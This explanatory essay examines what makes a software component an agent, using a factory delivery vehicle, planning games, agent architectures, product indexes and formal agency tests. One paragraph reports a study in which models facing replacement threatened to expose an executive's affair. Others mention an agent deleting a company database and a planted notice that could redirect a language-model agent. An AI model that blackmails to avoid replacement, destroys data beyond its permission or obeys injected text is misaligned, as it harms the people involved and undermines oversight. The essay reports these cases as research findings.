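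The other version, state-action fairness, drops probabilities and assumes only that if the vehicle repeats an action from the same state forever, each possible outcome keeps occurring. Aminof and colleagues report that the two versions agree when the goal is only to reach a place, but can disagree when the goal concerns a whole sequence of events. Suppose the vehicle makes deliveries all day and the door strictly alternates between closing and staying open. Both outcomes keep occurring, but the vehicle never gets through on two consecutive attempts, whereas with a random door it eventually would. Aminof and colleagues also found that published planning algorithms were based on a confusion between the two versions.

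Neither version holds if a caretaker locks the door for the night. The vehicle would then drive back and forth between Start and Ramp without hitting anyone or delivering anything. The model of the door would be wrong, and correct computation from that model would not show the error.

Timing adds a further difficulty. In a board game the players take turns, but a worker doesn't wait for the vehicle to finish its move. Maler and colleagues illustrate planning in real time with a pursuit game, which translates easily to the yard. The vehicle needs e₁ seconds to reach a junction, e₂ seconds to reach either of two gates from there, and e₃ seconds to pass through and finish. At some point within d seconds of the start, a truck will block one of the gates. The vehicle has a winning strategy for a deadline of c seconds exactly when

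max(d, e₁) + e₂ + e₃ < c

The vehicle's strategy is to wait at the junction until the truck has committed to a gate, then take the other one. A stationary vehicle may therefore be carrying out its plan. If the vehicle needs 10 seconds to reach the junction, the truck may take up to 20 to choose, and the remaining stages take 15 and 5 seconds, the vehicle is guaranteed to meet any deadline longer than 40 seconds.

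### From a train shuttle to a driverless car

How hard this game is to play depends heavily on the environment. Sifakis compares several machines, including the four below.

| Machine | Environment | What it senses | How it plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train shuttle | Its cars, their equipment and the passengers | Numbers for position, speed and the state of equipment | A controller prepared beforehand for safety, with other commands computed on the way |
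| Chess robot | The board, the pieces and an opposing robot | Still images of the board | Chooses a strategy for each position, with the help of stored patterns |
| Soccer robot | The other players, the ball, the goalposts and the lines | Moving images, in real time | Combines attack and defence under strict time limits |
| Driverless car | A changing set of vehicles and obstacles, traffic signals and communication equipment | Data from several kinds of sensor | Balances safety and other goals while other cars pursue theirs |

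The machines differ in which tasks are hard for them. The shuttle has little to interpret because its inputs are already numbers. The chess robot has a much harder planning problem, but perception is easy because the positions of the pieces are seldom in doubt. Sifakis considers only the robot's goals and planning complex, and describes its environment as fully observable and controllable. But he notes in his 2026 article that the opponent's moves are uncontrollable actions, so "controllable" can't be quite right by his own definitions.

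The soccer robot faces the same kind of contest without the pauses, so a good plan that comes a second late may be useless. The rules of soccer are fixed and well understood, whereas traffic rules vary with the situation and are hard to state formally. A driverless car also can't know in advance how many other agents it will meet. Their goals may conflict with its own, and all of them have to reach some agreement in real time.

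The delivery vehicle falls between the soccer robot and the car. The factory can fix the layout of the yard, write its traffic rules and train its staff, but it can't list every visitor, dropped tool or badly parked truck. Engineers can also make planning easier by changing the environment. If the factory fenced off the walkway beside Narrow, no worker could step out, and the planner could keep the shorter route.

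### World and Self

In his September 2026 article, Sifakis reorganises these functions around a division between the World and the Self. The World is everything outside the agent, including other agents and the rules that apply among them. The Self is the agent's own hardware, software and knowledge. The agent receives its inputs from the World, but its actions can change both the World and the Self.

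Goals come in two kinds, and an agent needs both. An invariant goal is a condition the agent must always maintain, such as not colliding with anything. A transient goal is something to reach and then set aside, such as finishing a delivery. In the example above, avoiding Bad is an invariant goal and reaching Target is a transient one. A vehicle with only the invariant goal could satisfy it by staying parked, and one with only the transient goal might drive straight through Narrow.

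Three modules share a knowledge base, which contains the agent's goals, its abilities, the rules it must follow and a description of its current state. The perception module turns sensor data into a description of the World and checks it for consistency. If the description implies that the vehicle is inside a wall, for instance, the module corrects it or raises an alarm.

Whenever the World changes, the reactive module predicts how events might unfold, as a tree of the vehicle's possible actions and the environment's possible responses. It then selects the goals that apply and searches for a plan that respects physical limits and rules. It carries out only the first action of that plan before updating its description of the World.

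The proactive module monitors the Self. Its job is to maintain the agent's operating conditions, which Sifakis sorts into four types:

- survival, such as having enough energy and memory
- safety and security, such as freedom from hardware faults and intruders
- self-fulfilment, which means keeping skills and knowledge up to date
- social recognition, which means that other agents still accept the agent's work as reliable

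When a condition fails, the proactive module assembles a set of goals that could restore it. Sifakis calls this set a meta-goal. The module discards the goals that are impossible or forbidden, chooses the most useful of the rest, and passes it to the reactive module as a transient goal. For example, when a vehicle runs low on power, the proactive module might consider two charging stations and a battery swap, and the reactive module would plan the journey to the chosen one.

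Sifakis's example of social recognition is a delivery robot in a factory. A sensor fault makes it leave several packages in the wrong places, and the warehouse system, the receiving robots and the human supervisors stop relying on it. The robot could request a diagnostic check, offer to make test deliveries, or ask a person to verify its next few deliveries. It considers how much time and energy each option would take and how urgent the waiting deliveries are.

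Goals and operating conditions are hard to separate. Sifakis says a charged battery is a prerequisite for pursuing goals, not a goal itself, yet he lists keeping resource use within reasonable limits among the invariant goals. The difference may be in how the software uses them. The planner rejects any plan that would break an invariant goal, whereas a failed operating condition triggers a repair. A careful engineer would probably use the battery level in both ways, so that the vehicle never starts a journey it can't finish.

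"Proactive" has a narrower meaning in this module than it had in the 1990s. A gate agent that opens shortly before a scheduled delivery is pro-active by Wooldridge and Jennings's definition, but in Sifakis's architecture that behaviour would belong to the reactive module, because it repairs nothing in the agent itself. His claim that most agent architectures support only reactive behaviour therefore doesn't mean that most agents do nothing until called.

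### How far current systems fall short

Sifakis thinks existing AI agents are far from this architecture. He describes them as unreliable and mostly confined to digital tasks, such as reserving a restaurant table or summarising a document, and says they fail in the unpredictable physical world. He considers prediction and planning their greatest weakness.

His technical argument is that planners built on language models may explore many lines of reasoning but end up with a fixed sequence of actions, while the game described above calls for a policy that includes a response to each thing the environment might do. An agent could make a new sequence after every step, much as Sifakis's own reactive module does. This works on the ramp, where a vehicle that the door sends back to Start can plan again, but not in Narrow. The shortest sequence is Start, Narrow, Target, and once a worker has stepped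 out, there may be no safe plan left. Frequent replanning helps with transient goals, but an invariant goal requires the planner to consider the worker before the vehicle enters the aisle.

Sifakis raises a similar problem with reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system by rewarding good results. Standard methods maximise the expected reward, but they don't guarantee that the system will respect a safety limit at every moment, especially in situations it never met in training.

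The business figures he cites are weaker support, because they are better evidence about trust and profit than about what agents can do. The research firm Gartner predicts that companies will cancel more than 40 per cent of projects involving AI agents by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value and poor risk controls. A firm may cancel a costly project even if its agent plans well. Forrester, another research firm, found in 2026 that about three-quarters of enterprises were adopting agents but only a tiny minority were running them in production.

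Some of Sifakis's other sources suggest that he understates what agents can do. One is a May 2026 news report about an AI agent that reportedly deleted a company's entire database, which requires considerably more access than booking a table. He also discusses the robotaxis that already drive among pedestrians and other cars in American cities. They have to plan in a changing physical environment, so not all AI agents are limited to planning in static ones.

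The reliability argument is much stronger, because an agent can succeed most of the time and still not be safe enough. Sifakis wants failure rates of around 10⁻⁸ per hour for safety-critical tasks, or one failure in 100 million hours. A thousand vehicles running nonstop would take more than eleven years to accumulate that many hours, so road testing alone can't show that a new design meets the standard. Simulation can cover more hours, but those hours only count as evidence if the simulated situations resemble real ones.

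He also calculates that a system that translates requests into database queries with 90 per cent accuracy would get ten in a row right only about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). This assumes that errors are independent and go uncorrected, so a system that checks its results could do better. In a 2024 study of four open autopilots, Sifakis and his co-authors found that an autopilot could handle a difficult traffic scenario but fail an easier version of it. That undermines the usual practice of testing the worst cases and assuming that the rest will be fine, although the results may not apply to the commercial vehicles of 2026.

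Agents that are each reliable can still fail as a group. Robotaxis blocked roads in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025. Sifakis describes a fleet that jammed an intersection for hours even though every vehicle followed its program correctly. Each vehicle's moves were uncontrollable actions for the others, and none could clear the jam alone.

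## Can something that runs a fixed program be an agent?

The delivery vehicle's route planner runs the same code every day, and so does the small program that holds the wheels at the desired angle. If running unchanged code made a component a fixed object, no software could be an agent. Engineers who contrast agents with fixed components must therefore mean that something other than the code is fixed.

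The fixed part of a program could be its code, its policy or its goal. A component's code is fixed if its instructions stay the same while it runs. Its policy is fixed if its designers chose every response before it started running. Its goal is fixed if it always works towards the same condition.

| Component | Code | Policy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Fixed | Fixed for each setting of the dial | Changes when someone turns the dial |
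| Chess program | Fixed | Worked out move by move | Always to win |
| Route planner | Fixed | Worked out for each journey | Changes with each delivery |

Researchers mostly disagree about whether a component with a fixed policy, meaning one whose response to every input is already settled, can be an agent. Their usual example is a thermostat. Anyone can give it a new goal by turning the dial, but each setting fixes its response to every temperature. A chess program, by contrast, always has the same goal, but its programmers don't know what move it will make in most positions.

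### The thermostat

Franklin and Graesser put humans at the top of their range of agents and the thermostat at the bottom. A thermostat has one or two senses, a single action and an "absurdly simple control structure", but it meets every requirement of their definition, as does a bacterium. They also say that every agent has four properties, including being goal-oriented, which they explain as not simply acting in response to the environment. A thermostat only responds to its environment, so they don't apply their own terms quite consistently.

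Poole and Mackworth also count the thermostat as an agent in *Agents Situated in Environments*, part of their 2023 AI textbook. They call an agent purposive if it prefers some states of the world to others and acts to reach the ones it prefers. A preference for a comfortable room is "embedded" in the thermostat, although the thermostat arguably doesn't know this. The preference is really the designer's, as they say is often the case.

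Sifakis calls the thermostat an automated agent but not an autonomous one, so he disagrees with Franklin and Graesser more about the word "autonomous" than about "agent". He adds that factories often use automated agents in processes whose autonomy comes from people. For example, programmable controllers run the production line, while trained staff supervise it and coordinate the whole process.

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, uses a much stricter definition, which requires an agent to generate its course of action while it runs. This excludes the thermostat and any other component with a fixed policy, as well as a robot that follows a trajectory chosen in advance.

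These authors agree about what a thermostat does, but they define "agent" differently because they want the definition for different purposes. Poole and Mackworth need a wide definition because they want a single framework that covers everything from a thermostat to a team of robots to society. Foster wants to pick out the systems that existing operating systems and programming languages control badly, and thermostats are not among them. For someone who has to decide who is responsible for a decision, the narrow definition looks more useful at first, because an engineer can write a thermostat's entire policy on one line ("on below 19 degrees, off above 21") and take responsibility for it.

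### Ascribing beliefs and goals

In his 1979 essay *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy defended the kind of language the wide definition relies on. He thought it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people understand the machine, predict what it will do, or repair it. McCarthy gave the thermostat three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK, and the goal that the room should be OK. He admitted that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, but he chose it because its simplicity makes clear what ascribing a belief involves.

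The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed a related idea from the early 1970s onwards. Someone who knew enough could predict a chess computer's moves from the physics of its chips or from its design. Most opponents don't know enough to do either, so they assume that it wants to win, knows the rules and will do what makes sense. They therefore expect it to take an undefended queen. Dennett called this the intentional stance. He held that if the stance reliably predicts a system's behaviour, the system really does have beliefs and goals, and there is no further fact to discover.

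On either account, a machine that runs fixed code or follows a fixed policy can be an agent if describing it as having goals helps someone understand it. Similarly, Poole and Mackworth call being purposive "a modeling assumption". They suggest that it may be appropriate to treat a drug-sniffing dog as purposive in one application and a dog as part of the environment in another.

One objection is that this counts too many things as agents. The first edition of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* lists the wind, gravity and a lamp as agents, though not necessarily purposive ones. Franklin and Graesser concede that their class of agents is too large to be useful without further restrictions. Beliefs ascribed to simple systems are also hard to check. McCarthy ascribes beliefs about the room to a thermostat, whereas in *Agent Design Space* Poole and Mackworth give a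 thermostat two belief states, "off" and "heating", which describe the heater. Inspecting the thermostat's mechanism wouldn't settle which account is right.

Dennett anticipated the objection with the example of a lectern. Saying that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there correctly predicts that it won't move, but everyone could predict that anyway. The intentional stance is worth using only when it gives predictions that people couldn't easily get otherwise.

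This reply deals with lecterns and lamps, but it leaves the thermostat on the borderline, because we can predict the same things with about the same effort from its goal or from its one-line rule. The route planner is a much stronger case for agency. A worker who knows that the vehicle is taking a package to the paint shop can predict, without having read any of the search algorithm, that it will go round a parked truck. Researchers have since turned Dennett's idea into formal tests.

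However, a description that is useful to the worker may be useless to the engineer who wrote the planner and can read its code. Agency in this sense depends partly on what the observer knows, so it alone can't establish what the engineer should have foreseen, which matters more when something goes wrong.

### Executing a policy and generating one

Foster looks at how a system produces its behaviour, regardless of who is observing it. A system executes a policy if its mapping from observations to actions exists before it meets any particular situation, and generates a policy if it constructs a course of action after receiving a goal. He summarises the distinction as "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal", where "process" is the term in operating systems for a running program.

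He describes a continuum with four points. Each step moves more of the decision about what the system will do from design time to run time.

| Point on the continuum | Example in the factory yard |
|---|---|
| Fixed procedure | The routine that sounds the horn, waits three seconds and reverses |
| Parameterised policy | A speed controller that keeps to whatever limit the site manager enters |
| Planner or synthesiser | The route planner, which searches a map that engineers drew |
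| Open-ended policy generator | A language model with access to the vehicles, the schedule and email, which the manager tells to clear the backlog at the paint shop |

Foster reserves the word "agency" for the far end, and he breaks an agent into four parts, written (G, Π, M, E):

- G is the goal specification, which may be incomplete and may change. "Clear the backlog" leaves open whether overtime is acceptable.
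- Π is the policy generator. It produces a plan, a single action or a new subgoal from the goal, the agent's observations, its memory and its abilities.
- M is memory that lasts from one interaction to the next and affects later behaviour.
- E is the environment interface, meaning the actions available to the agent and the observations it can receive.

He offers this as a way to analyse an agent into parts, not as a finished mathematical model, and he leaves open what it takes to satisfy a goal. He also deliberately leaves authority out of the four parts. An agent may be able to delete a database without having permission to do so. That permission depends on the agent's relationship with its principal, the person or organisation on whose authority it acts, so inspecting the agent alone won't reveal it.

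### Four harder cases

Kubernetes is software that keeps other programs running across many computers. A Kubernetes operator is a program that compares the actual state of the system with the state an administrator asked for, and corrects any difference. If the administrator wants three copies of an ordering service and a machine fails, the operator starts another copy without anyone telling it to. It runs continuously, takes the initiative and works towards a goal the administrator can change, so by the standards of the 1990s it has a reasonable claim to be an agent. Foster says it is not an agent, because a developer specified the corrective steps in advance and it therefore has no Π.

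A classical planner is harder to classify. It searches for a plan within a formal model, like the one of the ramp and the narrow aisle. Foster's entry for Π requires only something that determines courses of action while the system runs, which a planner does. But he adds that the generator must be general-purpose and work without a complete model of the task, and a classical planner needs such a model. Under the stricter wording, the delivery vehicle's route planner is not an agent.

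His discussion of spacecraft has the same tension. He first classes autonomous spacecraft as systems that execute predefined policies, following mission plans with contingency branches. Later he acknowledges that Remote Agent, a spacecraft control system from about 25 years ago, generated plans in response to its goals and changing conditions on board.

A chess program also works from a complete model, because the rules of chess specify every legal move and its result. Foster's stricter wording would therefore exclude it too, even though Dennett's intentional stance works better for chess computers than for any other machine.

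The program may also change category during a game, from generating a policy to executing one. Programmers have computed perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces, and many chess programs look up the right move once few enough pieces remain. The opponent may notice only that the program has stopped making mistakes.

The last case is a trained neural network with frozen weights. The weights are the numbers that determine a network's output, and developers generally stop changing them before they release a model, so a language model in use is a fixed function from input text to output text. Foster concedes this, but replies that he isn't relying on novel behaviour alone. The important point for him is that the model can construct courses of action that its designers never listed, using tools whose effects nobody formally described.

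The concession causes more trouble than he allows. Foster writes a policy as a function from histories, meaning past observations and actions, to the next action. His generator takes a goal G and a memory M and returns such a policy, which then takes a history h and returns an action:

Π(G, M)(h) = action

If the weights and the surrounding code are frozen, Π never changes. One can then define a single function F that takes all the inputs at once:

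F(G, M, h) = Π(G, M)(h)

F maps everything the system receives, including its instructions, to what it does, and F existed before anyone stated a goal, so it is a fixed policy. A thermostat can be redescribed in the opposite direction, as a system that takes the goal of 20 degrees and "generates" the policy of heating the room when it is colder than 20. Many language models choose their words partly at random, so for them F returns probabilities instead of a single action, but adding randomness to a thermostat wouldn't make it an agent.

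So mathematics alone can't separate executing a policy from generating one, but they differ in practice in whether anyone could have examined the mapping beforehand. Suppose the route planner represents the yard with 20 yes-or-no facts and takes a thousandth of a second to plan from each of the roughly one million combinations. An engineer could run it on every combination in about 17 minutes. This would turn the policy generator into a table, which she could check for collisions before the vehicle moved. With 60 facts, the same exercise would take about 37 million years. A language model that accepts any text has far more possible inputs than that.

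Foster makes a similar point about checking. Engineers can inspect and test a fixed policy before they release it, but when a system synthesises its policy at run time, they have to verify the generator. He thinks it may be impossible to prove that an open-ended generator will never produce a dangerous plan, so he advises putting important limits outside it, in a small mechanism that engineers can verify. In the yard, a simple circuit with a fixed policy might cut the motor whenever someone is on the walkway, whatever the agent's planner has decided.

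The arithmetic suggests that the boundary is gradual and moves as computers get faster. It also depends on how much effort a team makes. A team that skipped the 17-minute check when it could have run it can't claim that the planner's choice was unforeseeable.

### "This is only planning"

Foster expects readers who know about automated planning to object that computers have been making plans for decades. He replies that a classical planner searches within a description of the world that engineers wrote. An agent built on a language model also has to work out the description itself while it acts, including which observations matter, what a tool will do, and whether it can undo an action.

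Suppose someone tapes a notice to the ramp door that reads "Door broken, use loading dock 4 until Thursday". The route planner has no entry for notices. Its cameras might classify the paper as a harmless mark on the door, and the vehicle would keep going back. A language model with a camera could read the notice, look for loading dock 4 on a site plan, ask a supervisor whether vehicles may use it, and plan accordingly, without any engineer having to foresee paper notices. Foster is right that this is a different ability from searching a map quickly.

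The notice also illustrates a weakness that Foster calls control-data ambiguity. The model uses the same mechanism to process its principal's instructions and text from its surroundings, so a prankster's notice could send the vehicle to the wrong side of the site. The older planner would ignore such a notice.

Foster's reply is less convincing as a way of deciding what counts as an agent. He says that the relevant models may be "represented only implicitly in a foundation model". If so, the language model does start with a description of the world, which it acquired in training. That description differs from the planner's map mainly in that no engineer wrote it and nobody can easily read it. Foster also goes too far in grouping reinforcement learning with the methods that need explicit state and action models before they run, because some reinforcement learning methods learn only from trial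 and error and never use a model of what each action leads to. His own continuum also puts planners one step from the end, which is odd if they are different in kind.

The reply therefore refutes the claim that nothing has changed, but it doesn't show that planners aren't agents. The route planner still qualifies under the plainer definition, which requires only initiative and goals. Foster has, however, identified an important difference among agents. If the route planner sends the vehicle into a wall because the wall is missing from its map, an investigator can ask who drew the map. But when a language model misreads a notice, there may be no line of code or file entry where anyone wrote down what the notice meant.

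### The model, the loop or the whole

A language model on its own takes in text and puts out text. To make it do anything in a yard, programmers put it inside a larger program, which passes it information, carries out the actions it selects and keeps a record. Such a program can be short:

```
history = [goal]
repeat at most 50 times
    action = model(history)
    if action is "finished"
        stop
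    result = carry_out(action)
    add action and result to history
```

The model's weights and the loop stay fixed while the system runs, and only the history grows. Yet together they can check the schedule, find that a vehicle is late, ask a driver why, and reassign a delivery.

Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* (December 2024, later updated) distinguishes two kinds of "agentic systems" built on a language model. In a workflow, "predefined code paths" determine when the program calls the model and what happens next, while in an agent, the model directs the process and chooses which tools to use.

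Suppose the factory uses a language model to handle messages from drivers. In a workflow, the program might have the model label each message as a delay, a breakdown or a question, and then follow the steps a programmer wrote for that label. The model can only choose among the branches the programmer wrote. In an agent, the model might read a message about a breakdown, look up what the vehicle was carrying, warn the paint shop and decide for itself when the matter is closed. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, because they are more predictable, and agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict how many steps are needed.

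The line between workflows and agents isn't sharp. In one pattern that Anthropic lists as a workflow, a central model breaks a task into subtasks that no programmer defined and hands them to other models. *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* announced a feature of Anthropic's programming tool that blurs the line further. Given a large task, the Claude model writes a script that coordinates tens or hundreds of copies of itself, and a separate program then runs the script.

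Anthropic's documentation describes the difference between a dynamic workflow and ordinary use as "who holds the plan". Normally Claude decides turn by turn what to do next. In a dynamic workflow, a script contains the loops and branches. The user can often read the script before approving it, and can save it to run again later. The software blocks the script from reading the clock or drawing random numbers, so a restarted run repeats the same calls. A plan that the model generated can therefore become a fixed procedure, although each copy of the model that the script calls still works out its own part of the task.

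This matters for Foster's claim about checking. People can still inspect a plan that a system works out at run time, as long as the system finishes the plan before acting on it and someone has time to read it. The route planner could show its route to a dispatcher before the vehicle sets off. Inspection becomes much harder when each step depends on the result of the one before.

The agent could be the model, the loop, or both together. Foster doesn't count a stateless language model as an agent, because it has no memory and pursues no goal from one interaction to the next. Without the model, the loop can't choose anything. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, published in January 2026, calls the program around the model the harness, and says that evaluating an agent means evaluating "the harness and the model working together".

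An example from the earlier guide supports this. When Anthropic's engineers built an agent to repair software, the model kept getting file paths wrong after it moved to a different folder, because the paths were relative to the current folder. The mistakes stopped when the engineers changed the tool to accept only full paths, without changing the model. The tool was the easiest place to fix the problem, and someone who examined only the model would have missed it.

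### How products on the market divide

The same question arises for commercial products, where different firms often supply the model and the loop. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used products as they stood at the end of 2025. They set four practical requirements instead of choosing among definitions of an agent. A product had to work with little supervision, pursue complex goals, change things in its environment and handle a range of tasks. In practice, it had to be able to make at least three tool calls in a row by itself and choose its own tools, and it needed permission to write to a computer, not only read from it.

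The index grades autonomy from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user only observes.

| Type of product | Number | Usual autonomy level |
|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 1 to 3 |
| Agents that operate a web browser | 5 | 4 to 5 |
| Business workflow products | 13 | 1 to 2 while users design them, often 3 to 5 once running |

The business products are typically workflow builders. A customer draws a diagram of steps, some of which contain a language model that can act. An incoming email or a database change may then start the process with nobody involved. In Anthropic's terms, many of these products are workflows with small agents inside them.

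Such products reach level 5, the same as a browser agent that finds its own way around the web, because the levels measure the user's role, not who or what determined the steps. Staufer and colleagues explain that by "autonomy" they mean only automation without a human in the loop. By that measure, the routine that sounds the horn and reverses out of the bay would also score highly if nobody supervised it, though it would fail the other requirements for inclusion. A high level means that a person is unlikely to catch a mistake in time, whether or not the machine chose what to do.

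The index also shows how different firms can control different parts of an agent. OpenAI controls both the model and the surrounding program in its ChatGPT Agent. HubSpot's Breeze, a product for building business agents, runs on OpenAI's models, while HubSpot's customers fill in templates and choose what triggers each agent. Staufer and colleagues call the resulting agent a joint product of the platform and the business user, neither of which fully controls or can see what the other contributed.

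If the agent is the whole combination, testing the model alone isn't enough. Staufer and colleagues found that few published evaluations covered more than the underlying model. Only four of the 30 products had safety documents specific to the agent: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The developers of some of the other products may have run thorough tests without publishing them.

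### Can a model have goals without the loop?

One can also argue that the loop matters less than this suggests. It contains nothing about deliveries, drivers or paint, and it would run equally well with any model and any task. On this view, the combination's preference for one outcome over another must come from the goal someone typed in or from the model itself, and the loop only lets the model's preferences affect the world.

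In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences directly by asking language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. The questions needed no tools, memory or long task. Larger models' choices fitted a single ranking better than smaller models' choices did. This is some evidence that training leaves a model with stable tendencies to favour certain outcomes. It is weaker evidence of goals, because the models only chose between outcomes and did nothing to bring them about.

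Another approach keeps the loop the same and changes the model. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models from several developers control of email in a simulated company. Each model could discover that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Many threatened to expose the affair, some far more often than others. The surrounding program can't explain that difference. But the scenario was artificial and left the models few other ways to respond, so some may have been continuing a familiar kind of story.

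Anthropic gives a milder example in its 2026 guide. A test asked Claude Opus 4.5 to handle a flight booking under an airline's rules. The model found a loophole that served the customer better than the expected answer, and so failed the test as written. Nobody had programmed the harness to look for loopholes, so the example shows that the model supplied the method. It doesn't show that the model had an aim of its own, because the goal of helping the customer came from the task.

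Together these results make it hard to treat the model as a neutral part, like a motor that turns whichever way the planner commands. But they don't make a stored model an agent, because it computes nothing between calls and can't reach or maintain any condition in the yard unless something carries out its choices. A model can tend to favour some outcomes, but it needs a loop to pursue them, even if the loop is only a person who keeps copying the model's suggestions into another program.

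A harmful tendency in a model can also spread further than a fault in a badly written tool, because it can turn up in every product that uses the model rather than in just one. Staufer and colleagues report that almost all the agents in their index rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Nine of the 30 products let customers choose among models from different providers, and a customer who switches models may change what the agent tends to do without altering the workflow.

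## How could one test whether a component is an agent?

Researchers test for agency in two main ways. Some record what a component does and work out whether a goal or a fixed rule explains the record better. Others change the effects of the component's actions and check whether it then acts differently. Both tests give clear answers in small artificial worlds. But the tester first has to choose where the component ends and which goals or rules to consider, and these choices can change the answer.

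### Comparing goals with fixed rules

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. They treat a component as something that receives an input and returns an output at each step. A device hypothesis is a mapping from inputs to outputs, while an agent hypothesis is a goal plus the assumption that the component usually picks the best action for reaching it.

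Each hypothesis gives the recorded outputs some probability. The average over all the device hypotheses, weighted by how plausible each one was beforehand, is M_d. The same kind of average over the goals is M_g. If the tester starts out undecided between the two families, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Suppose, for illustration, that a tester watches the delivery vehicle make ten moves on a grid, with four possible directions each time. Each agent hypothesis gives the vehicle one of 16 equally likely destinations, and an agent takes the best move 90 per cent of the time. If all ten moves are the best ones for one destination, and the tester ignores the other destinations, M_g is 0.9¹⁰/16, or about 0.022.

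The value of M_d depends on which devices the tester considers. A lookup table with an independent random entry for each situation gives the ten moves a probability of (1/4)¹⁰. A device that always heads the same way, except for slips 10 per cent of the time, gives 0.9¹⁰/4 if all ten moves go east. The division by 4 is needed because there are four such devices, one for each direction. A slightly more complex device heads one way but turns in a set direction when blocked, and there are 12 of those.

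| Explanation | Ten moves east | Four east, two north round a wall, four east |
|---|---|---|
| Table of random entries | 0.00000095 | 0.00000095 |
| Device that always heads one way | 0.087 | 0.00012 |
| Device that also turns when blocked | 0.087 | 0.029 |
| Agent with one of 16 destinations | 0.022 | 0.022 |

The agent explains the record better than the random table by a factor of about 23,000 in both cases. The probability of an agent rather than the device that always heads one way is 20 per cent for the straight run, but over 99 per cent once a wall forces a detour. The device that turns when blocked explains the detour slightly better than the agent does, but it would do worse if the vehicle met a second wall and had to go south to get round it. So the tester needs a yard with varied obstacles, and has to think of the simple rules that might explain the record.

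Orseau and colleagues tried their test on a simulated triangle that moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device models could react only to the triangle's last move and the cell in front of it, which was one of six kinds. That makes 24 situations and 4²⁴ (about 280 trillion) possible tables assigning a move to each situation. The agent models had four possible goals, one for each balloon. Both kinds of model allowed for mistakes.

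| What the triangle did | Better explanation | How many times more probable it made the record |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million |
| Followed the walls | Device | Over 30 million |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 were enough | Agent | About 98,000 |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | Agent | About 700 trillion |
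| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 |

The triangle that took 66 steps was still classified as an agent because the balloon was hard to reach, so a device was unlikely to get there by accident. The triangle that switched goals was classified as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues assumed that an agent might occasionally do so. Without that assumption, the test would have strongly favored the device explanation. A tester in the factory yard could similarly mistake the vehicle for a device if a dispatcher redirected it halfway through a delivery and nobody told the tester.

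The random walk has a 92 per cent probability of coming from a device, but only if one of the two families is right, as the test assumes. Both families explain the walk poorly, since giving every move a one-in-four chance would predict it better than either did.

### The lookup-table problem

A large enough lookup table can copy any finite behaviour, so no amount of observation can prove that a component isn't a device. A table that copies ten recorded moves, for example, needs only ten rows, each with a situation and the move that followed. Using Bayes' rule addresses this problem by penalising large tables. With four possible moves, there are about a million ways to fill in ten rows, so the one table that fits the record gets about a millionth of the prior probability.

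However, the size of the penalty depends on how the tester measures complexity. Orseau and colleagues consider a very general version in which the devices are all possible computer programs, and a program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ. One of these programs is a general planner that accepts any goal. A tester can therefore redescribe any agent as this program plus a goal, which adds a fixed number of bits to the description. This limits how strongly the evidence can favor an agent over a device, however long the tester watches.

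Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising the computing time that a device needs, so that a device with a planner hidden inside it gets a larger penalty. But the agent hypotheses are not penalised for the time their planning takes, so almost everything may now look like an agent. To compensate, they propose doubling the penalty for the length of the goal's description. This may be sensible, but no observation of the component could show that doubling is the right amount.

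The test can classify a system as an agent even if its policy is fixed. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, a Go program. The network can pick strong moves from the board position without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while the goal of winning at Go takes a few words to state. If engineers replaced the route planner with an enormous table of its answers, the test would give the same result, because the table and the planner behave identically.

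### Measuring degrees of goal-directedness

The Bayesian test gives a probability that something is an agent. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead introduces maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how strongly a system's behaviour is directed towards a goal.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. To calculate MEG, the researchers construct a series of imaginary mice that pursue the cheese with different degrees of skill, and are otherwise as random as possible. An imaginary mouse with skill β chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility). They then find the β that best predicts the real mouse and compare its predictions with random guessing:

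MEG = max over β of E[ln π_β(action | situation) − ln(1/n)]

Here π_β is the imaginary mouse's policy, n is the number of possible actions, and E is the average over what the real mouse does. The best imaginary mouse also approaches the cheese 80 per cent of the time, so its average score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing scores ln(1/2), or −0.69. The difference is 0.19. A mouse that moved at random would get zero. One that always found the cheese would get 0.69, and so would one that always ran away from it, because always avoiding the cheese is as unlikely to happen by chance as always finding it.

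MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff and a wind that sometimes blows the agent off course. They made the task easier by widening the target from one square to four, and calculated MEG for the best policy at each width. The score for the goal of reaching the target fell from 37.8 with one square to 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. A generally lower score makes sense for larger targets, because reaching one is weaker evidence that the policy is trying to. When they used an algorithm to find the best-fitting goal, the score stayed between about 32 and 35, because the policy always headed for the nearest target squares and a narrower goal still explained its behaviour well.

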